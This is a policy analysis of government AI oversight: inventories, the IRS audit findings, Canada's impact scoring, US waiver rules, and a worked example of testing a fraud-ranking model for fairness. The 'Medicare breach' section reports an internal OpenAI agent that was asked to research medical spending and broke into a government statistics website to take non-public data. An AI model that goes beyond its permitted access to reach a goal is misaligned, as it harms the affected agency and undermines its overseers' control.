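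GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the American tax agency, the IRS, is the most detailed check of any single list. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS's internal list had 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. Much of that growth came from new uses, since the agency had started 84 of them in the previous three years. But 43 were already under way when the first list came out, and were added only in 2023 or later. A tool for spotting staff who might be a security threat took more than two years to be listed. In December 2024 the IRS listed 107 uses internally but published only 49, mostly because the rules let agencies withhold sensitive and research uses.

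GAO found faults in 62 entries. More than a quarter of uses had no benefit listed, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development listed. Such problems are common. GAO's first check of inventories across the government, for 2022, found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies.

Missing entries matter more than errors, because reviewers can't correct an entry that was never made. The IRS pays ID.me, a private company, to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology, and officials told the auditors they hadn't known that the company used AI. The agency's criminal investigators had several AI tools, also from contractors, for gathering online information about suspects, and none was on the list. The officials responsible knew that the agency had rules for AI but didn't know that the rules covered AI bought from contractors.

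By May 2025 the IRS hadn't searched its existing contracts for AI, and one official said there were thousands of documents to examine. Procurement staff warned that a keyword search would miss some, because contracts usually describe the result the government wants, not the technology. A colleague who had tried such a search thought it would work well enough, and the agency already owned contract software that could do it. A central body could run the same search across every department. It could also require suppliers to declare any AI in their services. OMB now tells agencies to ask for this information when appropriate.

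An inventory can list every AI model and still leave out some of the ways those models are used. The IRS built a model to pick tax returns to audit for research, and two other parts of the agency now use it to pick taxpayers they suspect of underpaying, but all three uses shared one inventory entry. IRS officials defended this because the aims were similar. GAO disagreed because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. GAO has the better argument, since auditing people for research differs from auditing them because a model flagged them.

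After losing staff in 2025, the IRS stopped checking the quality of entries and accepted forms with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. GAO criticised the missing details, but IRS officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. A central body should probably take the same view at first. A team can fill in a five-line form the day it starts work, and the body can ask the remaining questions later about the systems that turn out to matter.

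The Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, did not publish its first AI inventory until March 2026, more than five years after President Trump first ordered agencies to keep one. Its inspector general then found a pilot missing from the list. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the pilot looks for fraud in pandemic loans, and links it to a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. Managers disagreed, although it might flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. In July the SBA (2026) had announced that Palantir's software would help it expose fraudsters and support criminal enforcement.

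### Why price is a poor guide to risk

Central digital units mostly chose which projects to review based on cost. That makes sense for limiting waste, because a small project can't waste much money, but a £50,000 project can still treat thousands of people unfairly.

AI often reaches officials without any spending decision. In 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot Chat assistant to Word, Excel and Outlook for business customers at no extra charge, so an organisation could acquire an AI system through a software update. Other suppliers have offered their products to governments for almost nothing. OpenAI, for example, sold ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 each. A White House official told FedScoop that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more staff by the end of 2025.

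Staff can also use public tools that their employer never bought. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report for a court that was deciding whether a child could safely stay at home. The state's information commissioner reported in 2024 that the worker had entered sensitive details about the child, and that parts of the text played down the risk to the child. The department learned from its network records that nearly 900 of its people had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. A central body could also ask for such records.

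Copying an existing tool costs little. Canada's broadcasting and telecoms regulator built a chatbot, CANChat, that several other departments have adopted or adapted. Two more units began using the IRS audit model without a new purchase. A rule based on spending would miss these cases, even though the risk has changed.

Lowering the spending limit doesn't solve this, because free products fall below any limit. It also overloads reviewers, as GDS found with its smallest requests. The UK government already accepts that some purchases matter regardless of cost, since departments must list all cryptographic products on the new pipeline.

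A spending threshold is hard to dispute as a trigger for review, because the finance system records what each contract is worth. Whether a system has a serious effect on people is a judgement, and the department that wants to use the system usually makes it. Canada has gone furthest in turning that judgement into a score.

### How Canada scores a system

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board Secretariat introduced in 2019, applies when a federal department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a permit or pay a benefit. The system's cost doesn't matter, and its technology mostly doesn't either, because the directive covers any tool that assists or replaces a decision-maker's judgement, including one that follows fixed rules. The directive's scope is still unclear enough that officials published a guide in June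 2024 to help departments work out which systems it covers, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

Before putting a system into use, the department completes an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. About 65 questions measure risk, including whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable, whether the system uses personal information, whether its workings are hard to explain, and how easily someone could reverse a wrong decision. Another 40 or so cover what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting outsiders or testing the data for bias. Each answer carries points, and the risk points as a share of the maximum determine the system's level.

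| Level | Risk score | Likely effect of the decisions | Independent expert review | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, easily reversed | None | System alone | None beyond the programme's own |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, usually short-term | At least one expert | System alone | None beyond the programme's own |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The department's most senior official |
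| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, departments must publish the assessment, test for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision. From Level II they must also tell people that a system is involved, and at Levels III and IV they must train the staff who use it and have a backup plan if it fails.

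This has two strengths over a spending rule. A cheap system can reach the top level, and the burden grows with the risk, so a department with a harmless tool has little reason to avoid the form. Departments must also explain risks and benefits from the start, which is one reason the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, prefers Canada's approach to the American inventories. He would add a period for public comment.

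The scoring also has weaknesses. It adds up points from very different questions, so a system whose mistakes are irreversible may get a middling score if it uses a simple method and little data. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk also has its risk score cut by 15%. A system that scored 56% would fall from Level III to Level II, and the department could let it make decisions without a person. Rewarding good preparation is reasonable, but it seems wrong that consulting more people beforehand can remove the person who could catch the system's mistakes. A simple fix would be to place some uses, such as refusing asylum, at Level III or above whatever their score.

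The register and the assessment are also poorly connected. The register fields that Das and colleagues list include a system's vendor and the personal data it uses, but not its impact level. A reader who finds a benefits tool in the register would have to look elsewhere for its score.

### Departments grade their own systems

Canadian departments answer the questionnaire themselves, and American agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. In the 2025 inventories, the agencies gave that label to 445 uses, about 12% of the total. They decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact even though the rules presume they are, usually on the grounds that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" of a decision.

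Agencies apply that phrase inconsistently, and Brookings found that two in the same department treated similar cases in opposite ways. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not count a use as high-impact whenever the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact, while noting that officers didn't rely on the output alone. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across two years and found 32 that had lost a high-risk label since 2024, nine of them in law enforcement at the justice department.

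FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the personnel office has since advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. But if the software ranks an applicant 400th, a human may never read the application, and it is then hard to see what the decision rested on other than the ranking.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that officials often can't tell whether an output is the principal basis for a decision. It is much easier to tell whether the output plays any part. Using that as the test would bring in more systems, including some harmless ones, but reviewers can drop a harmless system in an hour. If a department wrongly rules out a system, nobody may look at it again.

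The number of reviews wouldn't be overwhelming either. If a central body reviewed all 445 uses labelled high-impact and the 110 that agencies ruled out, it would have 555 cases for the whole American civilian government. That is about 11 a week, fewer than GDS used to receive in a day. The true figure would be higher because agencies haven't reported everything, and a wider test would raise it further.

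Agencies also skip questions about the systems they do label. More than 85% of high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A safeguard may exist even when its field is empty, but neither a reviewer nor a person affected by the system can tell.

Departments should therefore propose a system's level, but the body should be able to overrule them. The body could publish a list of uses that always count as high-impact, including deciding whom to investigate, and require written reasons for any exception. It could then check all the exceptions and a random sample of the rest. A few surprise checks a year would probably lead departments to answer more honestly, including on the many forms the body could never read.

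### Defence, police and intelligence

Most AI rules at least partly exempt security agencies, which have the strongest reasons for secrecy but also make some of the most damaging mistakes. American agencies don't have to include AI in national security systems in their inventories, and the defence department and intelligence services don't have to submit an inventory at all. Canada's directive excludes national security systems, and the European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

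The police are usually covered but can withhold information. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets a body withhold details that would harm law enforcement, public safety or someone's commercial interests, or would help people cheat the system. The worry about cheating is reasonable, because a fraudster who knew that a model ignored claims below £500 could avoid detection by claiming £499.

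However, governments already publish a good deal about such systems without obvious harm. The US justice department's 2025 inventory includes 170 uses that support law enforcement, and the homeland security department's includes 86. Canada's register has entries from its defence department and describes a name-matching tool that border officers use to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, and its entry discloses that it exists without explaining how a traveller could avoid it.

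IRS criminal investigators told GAO that they might have left tools off the list to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief general entry on the main list and a separate, more detailed list for sensitive tools. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. When its rules on high-risk systems take effect, police, border and migration authorities will have to register their high-risk systems in a closed part of the EU database that only regulators can read.

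The sensible rule is to exempt sensitive systems from publication but not from registration, and to decide separately for each use whether it needs secrecy. A defence ministry's targeting software and the tool it uses to sort applications for office jobs don't need the same secrecy, yet the American exemption covers both. The intelligence services could give their register to whoever already inspects them in secret, which in Britain is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge.

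Allowing secrecy for individual AI uses has a drawback, because the department will usually decide what is sensitive. The IRS marked 65 of its 126 uses as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. The central body should be able to see the hidden entries and publish the number in each department, which would at least show when one department was hiding far more than others.

### Three systems under three rules

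An invented example shows how much it matters what triggers a review. A benefits department introduces three systems in the same year. The first is a model, costing £60,000 in total, that ranks benefit claims so that investigators can check the most suspicious. The second is a writing assistant that the software supplier switches on for 30,000 staff at no charge. The third is a new £12 million system for storing and tracking cases, which contains no AI.

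| System (invented figures) | £5 million threshold | £100,000 threshold | Impact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-ranking model, £60,000 | Missed | Missed | Reviewed before use |
| Writing assistant, no charge | Missed | Missed | Registered, and reviewed only if staff use it for decisions about people |
| Case system without AI, £12 million | Reviewed | Reviewed | Missed, unless it applies rules that decide claims |

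Under both spending rules, reviewers would examine the same system, the one without AI. In this example, cutting the threshold by 98% would only increase the number of other projects they have to read.

Suppose the department receives 200,000 claims a year and checks the 10,000 that the model ranks highest, delaying payment by a month. The checks find 1,000 frauds. If 2% of all claims are fraudulent, checking 10,000 at random would have found about 200. The department is pleased that the model is five times better than chance, but 9,000 honest people have waited a month for their money.

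Now suppose that 40,000 of the claimants were born abroad and receive 4,000 of the checks. That is one in ten of them, compared with fewer than one in 26 of the other claimants. The checks find fraud in 5% of the foreign-born claimants and 13% of the others. The model is sending investigators after foreign-born people on weaker grounds, but the overall success rate of 10% doesn't show this. The department would find out only if somebody asked for the results by group, and a reviewer looking at spending rather than fairness would have no reason to ask.

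The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Whether this model gets reviewed also depends on how the impact test is worded. Investigators make the final decision on each claim, so a department could argue, as the Small Business Administration's managers did, that its model isn't high-impact. The British standard would require a public record of the model, because it significantly influences decisions, but no outside review. Canada's directive would require an assessment, because the model supports a decision, and would probably place it at Level II or III, where an independent expert has to examine it.

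The writing assistant is harder to cover with any rule because its use can change. At first it only drafts letters, and one line in the register is enough. Six months later, a team starts pasting in claimants' medical reports and asking whether each person could work. Nobody has bought or installed anything new, but the assistant now influences who gets paid. An impact test catches this only if the team reports its new use. The department could help by prohibiting a few uses when it switches the assistant on and checking the usage records from time to time.

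The case system belongs with the ordinary checks on digital spending. At £12 million it could waste a lot of money, or fail and leave people unpaid, and an AI body would have little to add. It needs further review if it also works out who owes the government money. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this by assuming that people had earned their yearly income in equal amounts every fortnight, and it wrongly put hundreds of thousands of people in debt. Because the method was simple arithmetic, a body with power only over AI would have had no reason to examine it, but Canada's directive would have covered it.

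## Setting safeguards, granting waivers and stopping a system

A department can register its fraud-ranking model, score it as risky and still deploy it. To make a safeguard binding, a government must specify which systems it covers, what evidence a department must produce, who signs off, by what date, and what happens to a system that falls short. Most rules are vaguest about the consequences, and without them a department can treat the other requirements as a formality.

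### The American rule

The United States has the most detailed rule of this kind. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), issued on 3 April 2025, replaced a 2024 Biden administration memo and kept many of its safeguards. A 2020 law requires OMB to issue such guidance, and nearly all federal agencies have to follow it. The memo excludes AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies don't have to apply its safeguards. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a faulty system can't sue just because the agency ignored the memo.

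Under the memo, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services, or on critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets. This applies even if a person makes the final decision. The memo presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, from robots that could injure someone to software that screens job applicants. Detecting fraud against government services is on the list, so the fraud-ranking model would be presumed high-impact. The memo doesn't count software that only follows rules people wrote as AI, so it would not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme.

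An agency must put seven safeguards in place for each high-impact use.

| Safeguard | What the agency must do | What the memo leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results and plan for the risks | What result is good enough |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, get an independent review, and have an official sign to accept the risk | The reviewer can work for the same agency |
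| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system or its use | How often |
| Training | Teach staff to interpret the output and act on it | How often |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | What is suitable |
| Appeals | Offer people a timely human review | When an appeal is appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | When comment is appropriate |

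An agency often can't see inside a product it has bought, so it has to send the system questions and study the answers, or give test data to the supplier and collect the results. Sending questions is better, because a supplier that runs the test has an interest in the result.

Agencies had a year to comply. After that, an agency had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that lacked the safeguards, unless an exception applied. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, though the memo sets no maximum for either. An agency can also decide that a use isn't really high-impact, or grant a waiver, which is formal permission to go without a safeguard.

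The agency's chief AI officer grants the waivers. Every agency had to appoint this officer within 60 days, and could give the job to an existing official such as its head of technology. To grant a waiver, the officer must find, in writing, that the safeguard would increase risks overall or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision and must confirm each waiver every year. The officer must also report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the evidence, and the agency must publish a summary, but the memo doesn't require OMB's agreement. The same officer has to promote the use of AI in the agency, so the conflict between promoting AI and checking it exists in every department as well as at the centre.

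### What agencies had done by the deadline

The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. No one seems to have published how many high-impact uses met it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what reporters learned after contacting 28 agencies and reading their inventories.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Completed all nine compliance fields for these; moved four uses back to development or retired them |
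| Labor | 1 | Reported that it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Reported that safeguards were in place, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Some safeguards in place, with no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Requirements not all met; relabelled a records system as not high-impact |
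| Energy | 2, both relabelled | No longer subject to the safeguards |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Not updated | No new inventory and no reply |

The veterans' department did best. Its uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast scans, and its four withdrawals are the clearest sign that the deadline had an effect. But a completed field doesn't show that the test behind it was any good.

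Under the memo, the Environmental Protection Agency should have stopped its one deployed use. The agency told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its systems and would correct any problems. FedScoop doesn't report that the agency switched the system off. Homeland Security had a partial excuse, because a government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. But it runs some of the most intrusive systems, including Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database.

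Agencies also had more than a year's warning. The Biden memo set a deadline of 1 December 2024, and agencies that expected to miss it had to ask for an extension by 15 October, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. OMB could therefore see in advance who was behind. The 2025 memo has no such step, so an agency that needs more time has to stop the system, find an exception or miss the deadline without telling OMB.

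FedScoop describes only one waiver in use. The energy department's chief AI officer waived the independent review of a tool at its Los Alamos laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department doesn't class the tool as high-impact, so the tool didn't need a waiver.

The blanks in the inventories make it unlikely that there were so few waivers because agencies found the safeguards easy to meet. It is probably easier to decide that a use isn't high-impact, as agencies had already done for 110 of the presumed uses, than to get a waiver. That decision requires a written explanation to the chief AI officer, but not a yearly renewal or a finding that a safeguard would do harm. Some of these decisions were reasonable. The energy department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, which mostly helps staff write and search. But an agency can use the same process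 for a less clear-cut case.

### Who should grant waivers

Departments have a good claim to hold this power because they know what happens if a system stops, and sometimes a safeguard would do harm. If a hospital tool finds tumours that doctors miss, patients could die if it is switched off for three months while staff finish an assessment. A department can also decide in a day, whereas British departments sometimes waited weeks for central approval of their spending. When a department makes the decision itself, it remains clearly responsible for the result.

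The drawback is that each department then decides how much protection people get. The Federation of American Scientists points out that well-funded agencies can build their own checks, while smaller ones may struggle, including some whose tools have the greatest effect on poor people. The National Archives' officer may grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review, but nothing obliges other agencies to be as strict. A single department also can't see patterns across departments. If ten departments each waive the bias test for the same product, only the centre could notice that the product never passes.

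Workload is a weak objection to letting the centre grant waivers. If one in 20 of the 445 American high-impact uses needed a waiver each year, the centre would have about 22 requests to consider. A stronger objection is that the centre may be more eager to use AI than the department. OMB's memo urges agencies to "lean forward" on AI, and a central office with that aim might approve waivers that a cautious department would have refused. The department could then blame the centre when something went wrong, which is what British reformers disliked about the spending control.

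Departments should probably be able to waive a safeguard for 30 days in an emergency, but need central approval for anything longer. The waiver would lapse if the centre didn't reply, and the department's own official would still sign to accept the risk. Decisions that a system isn't high-impact should go through the same central office. If waivers alone became harder to get, departments would relabel even more of their systems as not high-impact.

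### Who can switch a system off

Australia's rules look stricter than the American ones in some places and looser in others. The current version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and is mandatory for most federal agencies, though not for defence or the intelligence services. One new requirement began in June 2026 and the rest start in December (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026), so there is little record to judge yet. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to deal with systems they already use.

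The policy covers, among other things, AI that materially influences administrative decisions, AI that deals with the public without human review, and AI designed to use personal data. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) can also extend the policy to another use by directing agencies to treat it as an elevated risk. An agency must start its impact assessment while designing the system and finish it before deployment. According to DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*, if the risk is high before any safeguards are applied, a board or senior executive must oversee the system and review it at least every 12 months, and the agency must report it to DTA.

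According to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026), Australia added a central committee in June 2026 to advise on new uses of AI that are still high-risk after safeguards, and on others that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. Its six members include the privacy commissioner, the national cyber security coordinator and the head of the country's AI Safety Institute, and the DTA's chief executive chairs it. The committee's advice isn't binding, and agencies remain responsible for their systems.

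The committee's caseload depends on the agencies' own ratings. According to *Human-centred values*, from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), an agency ends its assessment by listing its risks and controls and giving the remaining risk an overall rating. If it rates that risk as medium, it can avoid the committee. The DTA's *Appendix A* sets a goal of reviewing every high-risk case by early 2027, with a meeting every six weeks. Eight or nine meetings a year may be enough if agencies report few cases, but agencies may also be tempted to report fewer if they know the committee is busy. According to a briefing from Australia's Department of Finance, funding for the committee and the DTA's other AI governance work is A$7.7 million over four years.

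Britain relies on guidance. GDS published the *AI Playbook for the UK Government* in February 2025. Its ten principles include keeping meaningful human control at the right stages and managing a system throughout its life. Some of them restate laws that departments must obey anyway, such as data protection, but the others are not binding.

| | United States | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
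| Main document | OMB memo, April 2025 | Policy version 2.0, December 2025 | AI Playbook, February 2025 |
| Force | Binding on most agencies | Binding on most agencies | Guidance |
| Who checks a risky system before use | The agency, including a reviewer from outside the project | The agency, with central advice on the riskiest | The department |
| Who can switch it off | The agency | The agency | The department |
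| What the centre can do | Demand records and apply pressure through the budget | Bring a use under the policy, receive reports, give advice | Give advice, and refuse spending that is novel or above the department's limit |

In all three countries, the power to stop a system lies with the organisation that wants it. The American chief AI officer comes closest to an internal check, because the officer can revoke a waiver or declare a use high-impact at any time.

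Outsiders can sometimes force a department or company to stop using a system. In 2024 Britain's data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop scanning its workers' faces to record attendance. Campaigners also began a court case against the Home Office over a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, and the department dropped the tool in August 2020. But a regulator or court can act only on a breach of the law. A lawful system that is wrong a third of the time would probably stay in use, and the people it affects may never learn that it exists.

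### Taking the fraud model through a gate

The following example shows how a central body with the power to refuse a system could handle the fraud model from the previous section, which still picks 10,000 of the department's 200,000 claims a year. The model and all the figures are invented.

The department first sends the body a short file describing the model's purpose, the data behind it, what the supplier can change, and what investigators do with the ranking. The file also names the official who will accept the risk. It should explain how the department finds fraud now, because the model has to improve on the current method.

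The department then tests the model for three months on 50,000 real claims. It pays everyone on time and checks the model's 2,500 picks afterwards, so a bad model costs the department money but doesn't hold up anyone's payment. Investigators also check 500 claims chosen at random, without knowing which claims the model picked. They find fraud in ten of the random claims (2%) and 250 of the model's picks (10%).

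The body has also asked for the results by group. The gap is the same as before, with fraud found in 5% of the foreign-born people the model picked and 13% of the others it picked. The body's published limit requires the success rate in one group to be at least two-thirds of the rate in the other. The model fails because 5% is well under two-thirds of 13%.

The supplier removes nationality and some data that closely tracks it, and the new version ranks the same 50,000 claims. It keeps 2,000 of the claims selected earlier and replaces 500, so investigators have only 500 more to check.

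| Three-month test | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born claimants checked | 1,000 of 10,000 | 500 of 10,000 |
| Frauds found among them | 50 (5%) | 40 (8%) |
| Other claimants checked | 1,500 of 40,000 | 2,000 of 40,000 |
| Frauds found among them | 200 (13%) | 220 (11%) |
| Total frauds found | 250 | 260 |

The second version passes, and it also finds slightly more fraud. The 500 checks it dropped had found only ten frauds, no better than picking people at random. Fairness and accuracy won't always improve together. When two groups commit fraud at different rates, no realistic model can treat them equally on every measure of fairness, so the body has to choose a measure and publish it before the test. If it chooses afterwards, the department and the supplier will argue for whichever measure the system passes.

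The body approves the second version with conditions. The department may not delay a payment for more than ten working days unless an investigator finds a specific reason. Its letters must tell people that a computer ranking selected them and how to ask for a human review. It must be able to go back to random checks within a day, and the supplier must give 30 days' notice of any change. Each condition needs a date and a check. Germany has no rule for enforcing its conditions, but here the approval would lapse if the department failed to meet one.

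The approval expires after 12 months. A department that wants to keep the model has to apply again with a year of results, and if it forgets, it must stop using the model. This rightly makes the department responsible for renewal, because otherwise an overworked reviewer has to find time to reopen old cases. But if the reviewing body is slow, a useful system could be shut off even though the department applied on time. An on-time application should therefore extend the old approval automatically, once, for up to 30 days.

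Once the model is running, the department reports its checks, frauds found, delays and successful appeals by group every quarter. The body has to allow for chance when the numbers are small. The model should find about 40 frauds a quarter among 500 foreign-born people, but it could easily find 30 or 50 by chance. The fairness limit of about 37 is within that range, so one quarter below it should lead to an investigation. Two in a row should lead to suspension unless the department can explain them.

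This is less extra work for a £60,000 tool than it may seem, because investigators would have done most of these checks anyway. The test adds about 1,000 checks to the 10,000 they do in a year. A harmless writing assistant would need none of this work.

### When the supplier changes the model

In the seventh month, the supplier sends all its customers a new version of the model, which it has trained on more data and reports is more accurate. The department now runs this version, but the evidence in its file describes the old one. A check at purchase would miss the change because the department hasn't signed a new contract or spent more money.

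OMB's memo requires agencies to plan for a new assessment after a "significant modification", meaning a change to the AI or its use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Australian agencies must recheck their assessment after a material change. They should also watch for changes they didn't initiate, including those made by suppliers, and the policy suggests they could ask for information about such changes in their contracts.

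Both rules require the agency to decide whether a change is significant, which it usually can't know without testing. A supplier may in good faith call an update minor because it is minor for most customers. A safer rule is to run a quick test after every change to the model and hold a full review only if the results change.

For the fraud model, the old and new versions could both rank the same month's claims, about 16,700 of them. The department would know immediately whom the new version picks, before it knew whether the picks were right. Suppose the old version picks about 170 foreign-born claimants and the new one picks 280, raising the share of foreign-born claimants picked from one in 20 to one in 12. The department then keeps the old version and sends the new one back through the gate. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old version, the department returns to random checks until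 the review is over.

The department can't reuse its old test results to avoid this. Investigators know whether a claim was fraudulent only if they checked it, and the old version picked most of the claims they checked. If the new version picks different claims, nobody knows how many of them are fraudulent. That is another reason to keep checking a few claims at random all year.

A model can also become worse without any update. Fraudsters may learn what triggers a check, or a recession may bring in claimants unlike those in the training data. Staff may find new uses for the model, as the American tax agency did with its audit model. A test at purchase can't anticipate all of this, but quarterly results by group would pick up much of it. At each yearly renewal, the department should have to state who uses the model and for what, because statistics won't reveal uses it hasn't reported.

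### The Medicare breach

Regular results are useful for slow failures, but a sudden failure needs to be reported quickly to someone who can act. On 19 June 2026 an AI agent inside the American company OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament.

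The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute, then found a way into the Medicare site and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
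|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics site | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw in the site | 88 |
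| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. It went to the inbox where the public can report weaknesses in a website, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The staff who then read it confirmed the flaw and began fixing it, as their job required. But they had no power over the agent or OpenAI, and the officials who might have contacted the company didn't know about the incident.

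The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures work well for malicious attacks but weren't designed for an incident this new. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they didn't consider its wider consequences early. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

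OpenAI sent the email 29 days after it recorded the incident. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a serious breach of personal data, and a similar limit would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks. But the 72 hours start only when someone notices the breach. Nobody recorded the incident for the first 54 days, the longest part of the delay, and only a duty to check what agents have done could have shortened that period. Australia was at fault for the nine days of delay inside its government, which would be cheap to fix. A central body could run one staffed address for AI incidents and, on the day each report arrives, pass it to the agency that can fix the system, the cyber security team and whoever deals with the company.

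Australia's rules for its own agencies would have been little help here. They require each agency to have a process for AI incidents and a way for staff and the public to report concerns, but Services Australia wasn't using the agent, so the agent wouldn't have appeared on any register. The AI Review Committee looks at serious incidents only after the agency has finished its own response, which can help agencies learn lessons but is too late to intervene.

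On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced new duties on AI companies operating in the country. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they would have to report security breaches and accept independent checks of their most advanced models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks and disclose their safety plans. A new regulator could fine companies that refuse the checks or don't notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would do the testing.

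The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a time limit, covering cases where a model misbehaves as well as cyber incidents. Another was to look at a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. Neither is law yet, and "rapidly" still needs to be defined as a specific time limit.

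The breach sped up the government's plans and changed its approach. Ministers had already planned AI legislation for early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. But in July the assistant minister Andrew Charlton wanted every relevant agency and regulator to handle AI safety, rather than a single body, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). Four months later, the government chose a dedicated regulator.

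That regulator is for AI companies. Ministers also listed a framework for the government's own automated decisions among their priorities in July, according to Fraser (2026), but the November announcement was about developers. If an Australian benefits agency's fraud model started flagging the wrong people, the agency itself would still decide whether to switch it off.

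## Staffing the reviews and settling disputes with departments

Federal auditors found that in spring 2026 Germany's digital ministry had 28 days to judge more than 3,000 projects, and that those it didn't reach passed automatically. A body that could refuse AI systems would have the same trouble if too few of its staff understood them. It would also need an agreed way to settle disputes, because some departments will object to a refusal. Britain worked for years on the shortage of reviewers, mainly by choosing which projects they could safely leave alone.

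### Rating a project by its worst answer

Until 2024 British reviewers treated most spending requests in much the same way. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which ran the spending control at the time, then introduced triage, a quick sorting of requests before any in-depth review. CDDO's *Understanding the new Digital and Technology Spend controls* (2024) explains that departments differed widely in the size and skill of their own checking teams, and that the office wanted its reviewers to concentrate on risky and expensive projects.

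The department answered the questions listed in the Government Digital Service's *Risk and Importance Framework* online. For a digital service, they covered the cost, the number of transactions, whether the users were mainly vulnerable people, and how often the service had failed an assessment. A lifetime cost under £20 million was rated low and one over £50 million high. The highest rating on any question became the rating for the whole project, so a service that had failed two assessments was high-risk whatever its other ratings.

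This method suits AI better than Canada's points system, because one bad answer was enough.

One of the questions was about AI. A project got at least a medium rating if AI would play a significant part in decisions, including by making recommendations to the person deciding. It also did if the AI needed training on data for the department's particular purpose, or if AI features were a main reason for the purchase. This test is wider than the American "principal basis" test and would have covered the fraud-ranking model in the earlier example. But departments only had to answer the questions for spending above the thresholds, so they would not have applied to a £60,000 model.

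### Earned autonomy

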